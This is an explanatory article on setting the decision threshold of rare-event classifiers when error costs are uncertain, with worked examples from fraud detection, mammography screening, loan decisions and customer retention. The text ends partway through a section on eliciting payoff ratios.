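# Choosing the decision threshold of a rare-event classifier when the costs of errors are known only roughly

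## What is a decision threshold, and why is it hard to set for rare events?

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest card payments, or mammograms that show a cancer and those that don't. Most classifiers first give each case a score, a probability between 0 and 1 that the case is an event (the outcome somebody is looking for, also called the positive class). A person or a line of code then flags the case for action if its score is at or above a threshold, t. With t = 0.10, a payment that scores 0.12 goes to an investigator and one that scores 0.08 goes through.

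Estimating how likely an event is and deciding whether to act on that estimate are separate problems. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the score to the chance of rain tomorrow and the threshold to the decision whether to take an umbrella. Two people can agree that the chance of rain is 30% and still disagree about the umbrella because one minds getting wet more. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter".

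Thresholds used in practice can be very low. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs for breast cancer once a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive cancer exceeds 1.66%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a 10% probability of malignancy as the usual threshold for choosing between conservative and more extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour.

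A threshold of 10% selects cases with at least a 10% chance of being events only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of 1,000 cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 2%, about 20 turn out to be events. Not every classifier is calibrated. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) point out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a score need not be a probability, and that some scores are good only for ranking cases from least to most suspicious.

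### Four outcomes, and the trouble with accuracy

Each case is either an event or a non-event, and the classifier either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A flagged event is a catch (a "true positive"), and a flagged non-event is a false alarm (a "false positive"). An event that scores below the threshold is a miss (a "false negative"). Unflagged non-events are "true negatives", and when events are rare they far outnumber the other three outcomes.

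The classic demonstration is from 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions east of the Rocky Mountains. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the weather-research centre CAWCR, lists 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 predicted a tornado. There were 28 catches, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. The base rate (π), the share of all cases that are events, was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%.

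Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. But that would have missed every tornado, including the more than half that Finley warned of.

A classifier that never flags anything is wrong only about the events, so its accuracy is 1 − π, where π is the base rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the example of a 1% base rate, at which this useless classifier is 99% accurate. At a base rate of 0.5%, it is 99.5% accurate.

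Accuracy fails here because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to ranking them by total cost when both kinds of error cost the same. Equal costs are a strange assumption for cancer or fraud. Even so, when the same team used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), with a share above 50% at each.

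### The default threshold of 0.5

By default, scikit-learn uses a threshold of 0.5 for yes-or-no predictions. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold flags the cases that are more likely than not to be events, which maximizes accuracy. But accuracy counts all errors equally, so the default gives a missed fraud the same weight as a needless phone call to a customer.

*Mathematics of Data Science* describes 0.5 as an appropriate threshold when the two classes are about equally common and the two errors cost about the same. If the scores are calibrated, similar error costs are enough, however rare the event, because the score already accounts for the base rate. For rare events, 0.5 is usually a poor choice because people rarely build a detector for a one-in-two-hundred event unless catching it is worth many false alarms, and because few scores exceed 0.5 when the event is rare.

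In breast screening, the threshold for ordering further tests can be far below "more likely than not". Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists recalled 41.9 of every 1,000 for further tests, and 14.9% of those recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, or nearly six false alarms for each cancer found.

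Researchers sometimes blame a model for errors caused by the threshold. For example, decision trees (models that classify by a sequence of yes-or-no splits) have long been thought to be biased against the rarer class. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) argues that where the evidence for this comes from predictions made with a threshold of 0.5, the threshold is at fault.

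The default threshold can still work well, though. Scikit-learn's example *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses real card payments, with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions (0.17%). Given some assumed payoffs, a search over thresholds selected 0.03. On the half of the data held back for testing, accepting every payment earned €221,445, using the model with the default threshold earned €244,920, and lowering the threshold to 0.03 earned €249,433. The default achieved most of the improvement over accepting every payment, presumably because this model gives many of the frauds scores well above 0.5. Keeping the default can lose more money when the model has weaker evidence of fraud.

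### A running example

Suppose a classifier handles 100,000 cases a month, of which 500 are events, so the base rate is 0.5%. This is realistic for screening. Eisemann and colleagues report 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 for ordinary double reading in a large Swedish trial.

Suppose the classifier's only information about each case is one number, a signal x. The signal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, but its mean is 0 among non-events and 2.5 among events. Events therefore tend to have higher signals, with some overlap.

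Turning x into a probability is easiest with odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, here −3.89. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The attraction of log-odds is that evidence simply adds up on this scale:

- Before anyone looks at the signal, the odds of an event are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. The log-odds are −5.293.
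- A signal of x is more probable under one bell curve than under the other. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is x²/2 − (x − 2.5)²/2, which simplifies to 2.5x − 3.125.
- The sum is the calibrated log-odds of an event, 2.5x − 8.418.

A case with x = 0 therefore has a score of about 0.02%. Even a case with x = 2.5, the average signal for an event, scores only about 10%. Non-events seldom produce a signal that high, but there are 199 of them for every event, so those that do still outnumber events with the same signal by almost nine to one. The score does not reach 50% until x is 3.37.

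In this example, flagging a non-event leaves the operator 10 units worse off than not flagging it. This is the false-alarm loss, L. Flagging an event leaves the operator 490 units better off than missing it. This is the catch gain, B. The units can be euros or anything else, because only the payoff ratio B/L matters. Here it is 49, so the gain from one catch offsets the losses from 49 false alarms.

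Here is a month's work under three policies. The threshold of 0.10 is there purely for comparison.

| Policy | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Payoff compared with never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 500 | 0 | 99.50% | 0 |
| Flag at 0.5 or above | 96 | 404 | 38 | 99.56% | about 47,000 |
| Flag at 0.10 or above | 252 | 248 | 638 | 99.11% | about 117,000 |

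At the default threshold, the classifier catches about 96 events and raises about 38 false alarms. A high share of its flags, 72%, are events, but it misses four out of five events. Moving the threshold to 0.10 more than doubles the payoff but lowers accuracy below that of flagging nothing. Accuracy barely distinguishes a fairly good classifier from none, because no threshold here raises it above 99.56%, which is only 0.06 percentage points higher than with no classifier.

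### Judging scores without choosing a threshold

Two common measures don't require choosing a threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events flagged, for every possible threshold. In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 catches 19% of events and flags 0.04% of non-events, while a threshold of 0.10 catches 50% and flags 0.64%. The area under the curve is 0.96, compared with 0.5 for random scores. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event.

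Both axes are shares within a group, so the plot does not show the base rate and the curve is easy to misread. Howard and colleagues illustrate theirs with a threshold that accepts 31% of one class and rejects 94.6% of the other, which they call a useful compromise. In a sample of 100,000 split evenly between the classes, that threshold would catch 15,500 events and raise 2,700 false alarms. With only 500 events in the 100,000, it would catch 155 and raise about 5,400 false alarms. Whether that is still a useful compromise depends on the cost of a false alarm, which the curve does not show. Howard and colleagues also warn that the area under the curve does not indicate which threshold to use.

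The Brier score measures the quality of the predicted probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. A case with a predicted probability of 0.02 has a squared error of 0.0004 if nothing happens and 0.9604 if the event occurs. This measure can also look misleadingly good when events are rare. Giving every case the base rate of 0.5% yields a Brier score of 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005, which looks close to perfect even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between cases. Analysts therefore often report the improvement over this base-rate forecast, which Van Calster and colleagues list as the scaled Brier score.

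### What nobody knows exactly

The running example assumes known payoffs, calibrated scores and a known base rate. With calibrated scores, the two payoffs alone determine the break-even probability above which flagging is worthwhile, so the threshold can be set there. In practice, operators are unsure of the payoffs, the calibration and the base rate.

The payoffs are usually known least precisely. In the card-fraud example, scikit-learn's documentation puts the loss from refusing an honest payment at €5 and the gain from refusing a fraudulent one at €50, but notes that such figures are "not trivial to define". Experts also disagree about them. Van Calster and colleagues report that when researchers discussed the ovarian-tumour decision with clinicians from different countries, the reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician using the 5% threshold would accept 19 needless extensive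 operations for each malignancy treated, compared with 1.5 at 40%. A judgement about payoffs also ended Finley's forecasts. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen stopped them in 1887 because he believed that a tornado prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado.

A model's calibration tends to worsen when it is used somewhere other than where it was developed. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian-tumour model on 894 women whose data its developers had not used, and found 23% more malignant tumours than expected from its scores. Women in that group who scored just under 10% had, on average, a risk somewhat above 10%.

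The base rate also varies between hospitals and from year to year, and published figures may not measure the rate a classifier needs. For example, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank report that fraud made up around 0.002% of the value of payment transactions in the European Economic Area in 2024 (EBA, 2025). A classifier that scores one payment at a time needs the percentage of payments that are fraudulent.

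An operator can check calibration and the base rate against observed outcomes, but this is slow when events are rare, and the threshold can limit which outcomes the operator sees. If the operator in the running example learns the truth about a case only by investigating it, a threshold of 0.5 yields 134 known outcomes a month out of 100,000 cases, and the 404 missed events go unrecorded.

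## How do the payoffs determine the best threshold?

An operator who knows the payoffs and has calibrated scores can find the best threshold with a few lines of algebra. The calculation starts from a table of four payoffs, one for each combination of decision and outcome. In the running example, suppose investigating a flagged case costs 10 units whatever the investigator finds, and missing an event costs 500.

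| | Event | Non-event |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | −10 | −10 |
| Leave alone | −500 | 0 |

The two entries differ by 490 in the event column and by 10 in the non-event column, which matches the B and L used so far.

Flagging a case costs 10 whether or not it is an event. If the case has probability p of being an event, leaving it unflagged costs 500 with probability p, or 500p on average. Flagging is at least as good when 500p is at least 10, which means p is at least 0.02.

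The general derivation follows the same steps, with payoffs a for flagging an event, b for flagging a non-event, c for not flagging an event and d for not flagging a non-event.

1. The expected payoff of flagging is pa + (1 − p)b.
2. The expected payoff of leaving the case alone is pc + (1 − p)d.
3. Flagging is therefore better by p(a − c) − (1 − p)(d − b).
4. The difference a − c is the catch gain B, and d − b is the false-alarm loss L. So the operator should flag when pB is at least (1 − p)L.
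5. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, t* = L/(L + B).

In odds, the rule is to flag a case when p/(1 − p) is at least L/B, which here means odds of 1 to 49 or better. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule based only on a classifier's score has a higher expected payoff than calibrating the score and applying t*, so a better decision would need extra information about the case.

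The expression in step 3 also simplifies to (L + B)(p − t*), which is the expected gain from flagging a case with probability p. In the running example, flagging a case with a 3% probability gains 5 units on average, and flagging one with a 12% probability gains 50.

### Which features of the table matter

Only the differences within a column affect the threshold. Adding 500 to both entries in the event column changes the payoff for a catch to +490 and the payoff for a miss to 0, but the gap between them is still 490. The operator chooses the row but not the column, so adding a constant to a whole column can't favour either decision.

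Multiplying every entry by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold either, since L and B are scaled equally. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* gives an example in which the threshold stays at 0.8 after 7 is added to every cost and the results are divided by 20. So the decision depends on the four numbers in the table only through the payoff ratio B/L.

Some tables make no sense, however. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, requires that a wrong decision always cost more than the right one, for events and non-events alike, so L and B must both be positive. If B is positive but L is zero or negative, false alarms do no harm and the operator should flag everything. If L is positive but B is zero or negative, catching an event does no good and the operator should flag nothing. Elkan leaves the case where both are negative to the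 reader. The inequality then reverses, and the best policy is to flag the cases *least* likely to be events. Two negative values usually mean that somebody has swapped the table's rows.

A subtler mistake is to measure payoffs from different baselines. Elkan's example is a widely used set of German loan applications, published with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two costs for refusing should be equal. The published table counts the forgone profit of 1 as a cost of refusing a good customer, but doesn't count the same profit as a gain when the bank lends to one.

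Elkan tests the table on two groups of four customers. With one customer of each type, the bank gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. With four customers who all borrow and repay, it gains 4. The two groups' costs should therefore differ by 8, but the table gives them costs of 6 and 0.

This mistake does not change the threshold. If default is the event and refusal is the flag, the published table has B = 5 and L = 1, so the bank should refuse anyone with at least a one-in-six chance of defaulting. A corrected table, with 0 for refusing either kind of applicant, −5 for a default and +1 for a repaid loan, has the same differences and therefore the same threshold. The error cancels when the bank compares two policies on the same applicants, but it matters when the bank forecasts its profit or compares two months with different shares of good customers.

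Mixing baselines *within* a column does change the threshold. Suppose an analyst enters −1 for refusing a good customer, because of the forgone profit, and +1 for lending to one. The profit counts twice, so L doubles to 2 and the threshold rises from 16.7% to 28.6%. Elkan advises recording gains and losses relative to the decision-maker's position just before the decision, which makes such double counting easier to avoid.

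### The running example at its best threshold

With L = 10 and B = 490, t* is 10/500, or 0.02. A case reaches that score when its signal x is about 1.81. The table below compares this threshold with three others.

| Threshold | Events caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are events | Accuracy | Payoff compared with never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 38 | 72% | 99.56% | about 47,000 |
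| 0.10 | 252 | 638 | 28% | 99.11% | about 117,000 |
| 0.02 | 377 | 3,490 | 9.8% | 96.39% | about 150,000 |
| 0.01 | 417 | 6,280 | 6.2% | 93.64% | about 142,000 |

The best threshold earns more than three times as much as the default of 0.5. A perfect classifier would earn 245,000, and this one earns about 61% of that at its best threshold.

At the best threshold, the classifier raises about nine false alarms for each catch, and one catch is worth enough to offset 49. Many managers would still think the system was broken, because fewer than one flag in ten is right and accuracy is three percentage points lower than with no classifier. If a manager insisted that at least half the flags be right, the threshold would have to rise to about 0.25, and the payoff would fall to about 80,000.

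Whether to lower the threshold depends on the number of false alarms per extra catch. The average of nine false alarms per catch is misleading here because it includes cases with very high scores that the operator would flag anyway. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 adds 125 catches and about 2,850 false alarms, or 23 per extra catch, which is well under the break-even ratio of 49. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds 40 catches at about 70 false alarms each, so the payoff falls. Among cases that score exactly 0.02, there are 49 non-events for every event, so flagging them neither gains nor loses anything.

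### The same rule on the ROC curve

Some medical tests report a concentration or a stiffness instead of a probability, and their users choose a cut-off by looking at the ROC curve. The best threshold is the point where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − π)/π) · (L/B).

Lowering the threshold slightly moves the operator up the curve, catching an extra share Δy of the events and flagging an extra share Δx of the non-events. Per case handled, this gains πBΔy and loses (1 − π)LΔx, so it raises the payoff as long as Δy/Δx, the slope of the curve, is greater than the expression above. The curve flattens as the threshold falls, so the operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope drops to that value. If an estimated curve is bumpy, several points may have the right slope, and the operator has to compare their payoffs directly.

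In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett draw lines with this slope, along each of which the expected cost is constant. In their example, non-events outnumber events five to one. If the two errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and the best point is on the steep lower-left part of the curve, where the classifier flags few cases. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the best point is far to the right. In the running example, the slope is 199/49, or about 4.06. The curve has that slope where the classifier catches 75.5% of events and flags 3.5% of non-events, which corresponds to a score of 0.02.

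The base rate π appears in this formula but not in t* = L/(L + B) because the slope of an ROC curve at a cut-off is a likelihood ratio, as *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) shows. This ratio is how many times more common a test result exactly at the cut-off is among events than among non-events. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying it by the odds before the test gives the odds after the test. At a signal of 1.81, the likelihood ratio is 4.06 and the odds before the test are 1 to 199, so the odds after the test are 1 to 49.

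A calibrated score already includes those prior odds, so an operator who raises the threshold further because the event is rare counts the base rate twice. An ROC curve doesn't include them, so a user choosing a threshold from the curve has to account for them separately.

Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh also describe a long-standing confusion in the medical literature between the slope of the curve at a point and the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. The line's slope reflects the average flagged case, while the curve's slope reflects a case right at the cut-off. Their example is a blood-sugar test for diabetes with a cut-off of 98 mg/dL, in a population where 10% have the disease. People who test positive have a 57% chance of diabetes on average, but a result of exactly 98 has a likelihood ratio of only 2.68, which gives a chance of about 23%. The cut-off of 98 is therefore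 best for someone whose break-even probability is about 23%, and much too low for someone who wants to act only above 57%.

#### A popular shortcut with hidden payoffs

Many medical researchers choose the cut-off that maximizes Youden's index, which is the share of events caught minus the share of non-events flagged. This choice implicitly assumes that B/L equals (1 − π)/π, because the maximum is where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, even though the method seems to require no payoffs. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that this makes the value of a catch depend on how common the disease is. A missed patient counts as much as three false alarms when the prevalence is 25%, but only a third as much as one false alarm when it is 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who minds a missed lung cancer more in one sex than in the other because the disease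 is not equally common in both.

In the running example, maximizing Youden's index amounts to valuing a catch at 199 false alarms instead of 49. The resulting threshold equals the base rate, 0.005. At that threshold, the classifier catches 447 events, raises about 10,500 false alarms and earns about 114,000, slightly less than it earns at the arbitrary threshold of 0.10.

Rousson and Zumbrunn found a similar problem in data from the Framingham Heart Study. They fitted a model of death from coronary heart disease to 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years. Maximizing Youden's index gave a cut-off of 0.306. Using that cut-off was worse than treating nobody for a doctor whose break-even probability was much higher, and worse than treating everybody for a doctor whose break-even probability was much lower.

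Smits doesn't reject Youden's index entirely. A screening test for a rare disease may need high sensitivity if a positive result only sends people to a doctor, and then the payoffs the index implicitly assumes could be roughly right, though they still need checking. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*, for example, uses the slope rule to set liver-stiffness thresholds for six scenarios and also reports Youden's cut-off.

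### When the payoffs differ from case to case

Catching a €5,000 fraud is worth more than catching a €5 one, but so far we have treated every event as equally valuable to catch. The derivation still works when the values differ, because it deals with one case at a time. Case i has its own false-alarm loss Lᵢ and catch gain Bᵢ, so its threshold is Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + Bᵢ).

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple payoff table. Investigating a transaction costs a fixed amount c, whether or not it is fraudulent, and missing a fraud costs the transaction's whole amount A. Then L = c, B = A − c, and the threshold is c/A. If c is €10, the bank should investigate a €1,000 transaction when the probability of fraud is at least 1%. At a probability of 10%, letting the transaction through would lose €100 on average, ten times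 the cost of investigating it. A transaction under €10 has a threshold above 1, so the bank should never investigate it. Elkan's condition applies here because investigating costs more than catching the fraud would save, which makes B negative.

In Elkan's own, more detailed table for card payments of x dollars, refusing a fraud earns $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest payment loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraud loses x, and approving an honest payment earns 2% of x. So L = 20 + 0.02x and B = 20 + x. The threshold is 23% for a $50 payment, 3.8% for $1,000 and 2.1% for $10,000. Unlike c/A, it stays above 1.96% however large the payment, because the fee lost by refusing an honest payment grows with the payment.

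Payoffs can also vary with medical risk. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies the four-cost formula to the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The best threshold is 38.1% when the assumed probability of a stroke is 2.5%, 29.3% when it is 3.7%, and 21.8% when it is 5.5%. These thresholds correspond to payoff ratios of about 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6, which rise in proportion to the stroke risk. Two patients with identical heart traces could therefore need different decisions if their stroke risks differ.

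Höppner and colleagues went further and built the payoffs into the training of logistic regression and boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees). They tested the models on the European card payments that scikit-learn also uses, and on 31,763 transactions from a large bank, 506 of them fraudulent. Every model used the threshold c/A. On the bank's data, cost-based training saved an average of €0.62 per transaction with logistic regression and €3.25 with boosted trees. The cost-based logistic regression had the highest savings on that data but the worst F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of events caught.

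All the models in these comparisons use case-by-case thresholds, so the comparisons measure the benefit of cost-based training but not the benefit of the thresholds. The threshold c/A also requires calibrated probabilities, but the training method doesn't produce them. The expected cost that Höppner and colleagues minimize is linear in the score, so training pushes each score towards 0 or 1, whichever has the lower expected cost.

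Other evidence for cost-based training is weaker. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) tested weighting the training cases by cost, resampling them and predicting the costs directly. They found inconsistent benefits across text, images and health records. Their costs mostly reflected how clear-cut a case was, such as how far a patient's blood pressure was from the cut-off for hypertension, so the result may not apply to monetary costs. Elkan also worked out how to shift a threshold by changing the mix of training cases, but recommended training on the data as they are and applying the payoffs afterwards. That is still the sensible default, and it avoids retraining the model when the payoffs change.

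### FraudFox: case-by-case thresholds at Amazon

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to choose which orders to pass and which to send to human investigators. The payoff table for an order of value v contains the profit margin m, the share d of the order's value lost to undetected fraud (usually 1 − m), the cost c of an investigation, and the cost f of annoying an honest customer.

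| | Fraudulent order | Honest order |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | −c | −c − f |
| Pass | −vd | vm |

Reading down the columns, B = vd − c and L = vm + c + f. The threshold is

t* = (vm + c + f) / (v(m + d) + f).

This is a hyperbola when plotted against the order value, falling steeply at first and then levelling off. One intermediate line in the paper includes c twice for a fraudulent order, but the final formula is correct. Butler and colleagues warn against the simpler rule of multiplying the fraud probability by the price and investigating any order for which the result exceeds a fixed sum. They call it "straightforward (but wrong)" because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator.

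Yet Höppner and colleagues derive that simpler rule as optimal, since a probability exceeds c/A exactly when the probability times A exceeds c. Both derivations are correct, but they assign different payoffs to investigating an honest order. Höppner and colleagues give it a fixed cost, whereas FraudFox's table also subtracts the profit on the sale, as if the order never shipped.

This entry makes a very large difference for expensive orders. Suppose an investigation costs $5, annoying a customer costs $10, and the margin is 10%, the figure Butler and colleagues use as an illustration.

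| Order value | Threshold from FraudFox's table | Threshold if cleared orders still ship |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 33% | 27% |
| $500 | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| $5,000 | 10.3% | 0.33% |

Deducting the profit keeps the threshold from falling below the 10% profit margin. If investigators clear most honest orders quickly and the sales go ahead, FraudFox's formula passes many expensive orders that would be worth checking, but the formula is about right if customers tend to cancel while they wait. An operator can tell which case applies by counting how many investigated honest orders end in a sale.

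The formula also assumes there are enough investigators. In the running example, the best threshold produces about 3,870 investigations a month. An operator with time for only 890 should use a threshold of 0.10. Investigating the last case would then still be worth 40 units more than leaving it alone, so the operator should be willing to pay roughly that much for one more investigation. FraudFox deals with changing limits by computing many versions of the model in advance and discarding any that another version beats on both the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation. Managers then pick whichever remaining version suits the current staffing.

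Fraudsters also complicate the choice of threshold because they can learn where it is. Butler and colleagues expect them to test the system and then place orders just below the threshold. FraudFox therefore weights past orders in training, with the weight falling exponentially with distance from the threshold. It also updates its model as the outcomes of new orders come in.

Butler and colleagues report the effect of deploying FraudFox only as a smoothed graph, which shows lower losses from missed fraud with the system than without it. The difference reflects how the system combines fraud signals as well as its threshold, and the graph leaves out the cost of investigations.

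## Where do the payoff figures come from, and what if nobody will name them?

The running example assumed that a review costs 10 and a missed event costs 500. A real operator has to get these figures from time sheets, accounts, medical trials or somebody's judgement. Many operators don't estimate them, and instead set the threshold by a limit on false alarms or by the size of the review team. Each of these limits still implies a price for catching one more event, which the operator can calculate and compare with what a catch seems to be worth.

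### Building L and B from their parts

Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, list the costs of screening people for past misuse of prescription opioids. Everyone incurs the cost of the screening itself. A positive result adds a follow-up assessment, a true positive also adds treatment, and a missed case adds the cost of leaving the misuse untreated. Each outcome also has a health effect, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If k is the money value of a QALY, the two payoffs work out as follows:

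- L = follow-up cost + k × (health lost through a needless follow-up)
- B = cost of an untreated case − follow-up cost − treatment cost + k × (health gained by catching a case)

The cost of screening does not affect the choice of threshold, because everyone is screened wherever the threshold is set. It matters when deciding whether to run the programme at all.

L is easier to estimate than B here, because a clinic knows roughly what an assessment costs. Most of B is much less certain. American analysts conventionally value a QALY at anywhere from $50,000 to $100,000, so two analysts who agree on the medical facts can still differ by a factor of two on the health part of B.

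The same pattern holds in other fields, with some components much firmer than others.

| Component | Where it enters | How to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Raises L, lowers B | Minutes per case times the wage | Few, apart from overheads |
| Customers lost to false alarms | Raises L | Compare departures among wrongly flagged customers and similar unflagged ones | Takes months, and the difference may be small |
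| Money recovered | Raises B | Records of past catches | Some of it would have come back anyway |
| Harm averted | Raises B | Trials, or judgement | Often has no market price |

In the running example, the threshold is the review cost divided by the harm, 10/500. Doubling the review cost doubles the threshold, and doubling the harm halves it. If the operator knows the review cost to within 10% but the harm only to within a factor of three, a more precise review cost will barely reduce the uncertainty in the threshold.

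The double counting that inflated L in the loan example can also inflate B. Verbeke, Olaya and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Causal Classification* against adding the missed benefit of a catch to the cost of a miss. Adding the two in the running example would double B to 980 and halve the threshold to about 1%, which would cost about 8,000 a month.

### A catch is worth only what acting changes

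The figure of 490 is also correct only if investigating an event prevents all of its harm. Investigators may arrive too late or be unable to repair the fault. If an investigation prevents the harm with probability q, then B = 500q − 10 and the break-even probability is 0.02/q. If q is 60%, the threshold rises from 2% to 3.3%, and if q is 20%, it rises to 10%. If q is below 2%, B is negative and no case is worth flagging, however good the classifier is.

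Customer retention is a well-studied case. A phone company wants to find customers who are about to leave and make them an offer. *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction* (Höppner, Stripling and colleagues, 2017) uses a payoff model with four quantities: the value V of keeping a customer (€200 by default), the cost d of the offer (€10), the cost f of contacting someone (€1), and the probability γ that a customer who was about to leave accepts the offer and stays.

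A customer who was going to stay anyway takes the €10 discount and costs €1 to contact, so the loss is L = d + f, or €11. A customer who was about to leave also costs €1 to contact, but with probability γ the offer works and the company keeps €200 minus the €10 discount. The expected benefit is therefore B = γ(V − d) − f, or 190γ − 1 euros.

The model treats γ as the only quantity that companies can't estimate well enough. It gives γ a beta distribution with a mean of 30%, which puts 95% of the probability between about 13% and 51%. The threshold varies a lot over that range.

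| Chance that a leaver accepts (γ) | Catch gain B | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | €24 | 32% |
| 30% | €56 | 16% |
| 51% | €96 | 10% |
| 100% | €189 | 5.5% |

The last row gives the threshold for a company that counts every identified leaver as a customer saved. At the average acceptance rate, the correct threshold is three times as high. V is also uncertain, because it is a forecast of how much a customer will spend over the coming years.

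#### Risk and responsiveness can differ

The retention model assumes that the offer works equally well on everyone who is about to leave. If it doesn't, a risk score can pick the wrong people. Verbeke and colleagues therefore use two probabilities for each group of customers: the risk of leaving without the offer (r₀) and with it (r₁). Their profit formula simplifies to

profit per customer contacted = (r₀ − r₁)V − f − d(1 − r₁).

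The company gains only from the reduction in risk, but it pays for every contact, and for the discount whenever the customer stays. Here are two made-up customers, with the same default costs as before.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of leaving without the offer | 30% | 60% |
| Risk of leaving with the offer | 25% | 58% |
| Expected value saved | €10.00 | €4.00 |
| Expected cost of contact and discount | €8.50 | €5.20 |
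| Profit from contacting | €1.50 | −€1.20 |

Both customers are well above the 16% threshold, and the second looks twice as urgent. But only the first is worth contacting.

Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues (2021) turn this into a decision rule in *To Do or Not to Do*. They derive the smallest reduction in risk that justifies acting, which is a linear function of the chance of a good outcome after acting. With the retention figures, this minimum is 0.5 percentage points plus 5% of the chance that the customer stays after getting the offer. It is 4.25 points for the first customer, whose risk falls by 5, and 2.6 points for the second, whose risk falls by 2, so the rule justifies the offer only for the first.

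Marketers have names for these groups. "Persuadables" stay only if they get the offer, "sure things" stay either way, and "lost causes" leave either way. "Do-not-disturbs" leave because the company contacted them, perhaps because the contact reminded them that their contract was about to end. Persuadables and lost causes both get high risk scores.

The ordinary threshold is right for many problems. Olaya and colleagues prove that it is the special case in which acting doesn't change the outcome. For example, blocking a payment changes who loses the money but not whether the card was stolen, so the probability of theft is the right thing to score. The ordinary threshold also works for prevention if acting removes the same share of the risk for everyone and never causes the event it is meant to prevent. In that case r₁ = (1 − γ)r₀, and the two retention formulas are identical.

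Checking whether that holds requires an experiment, because nobody can observe what the same customer would have done under the other decision. The usual method is to act on one random group, leave another alone and compare the outcomes. In the running example, leaving a random tenth of flagged cases uninvestigated would cost about 15,000 a month, a tenth of the payoff. A phone company may accept that loss, but a hospital often can't withhold care from patients it believes to be ill, so it has to rely on earlier trials, which may have studied different patients.

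### Asking how many false alarms one catch is worth

When the components of a payoff are too uncertain to add up, an analyst can ask the people responsible how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more event. Their answer gives the payoff ratio directly. The question is easiest to answer when it includes real counts.

Washton and Toma provide such counts. They trained decision-tree models on the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health and tested them on 1,937 people, 226 of whom had misused prescription opioids. They report one model at two thresholds.

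| Threshold | Misusers caught | Misusers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 139 | 119 |
| 0.33 | 116 | 110 | 207 |

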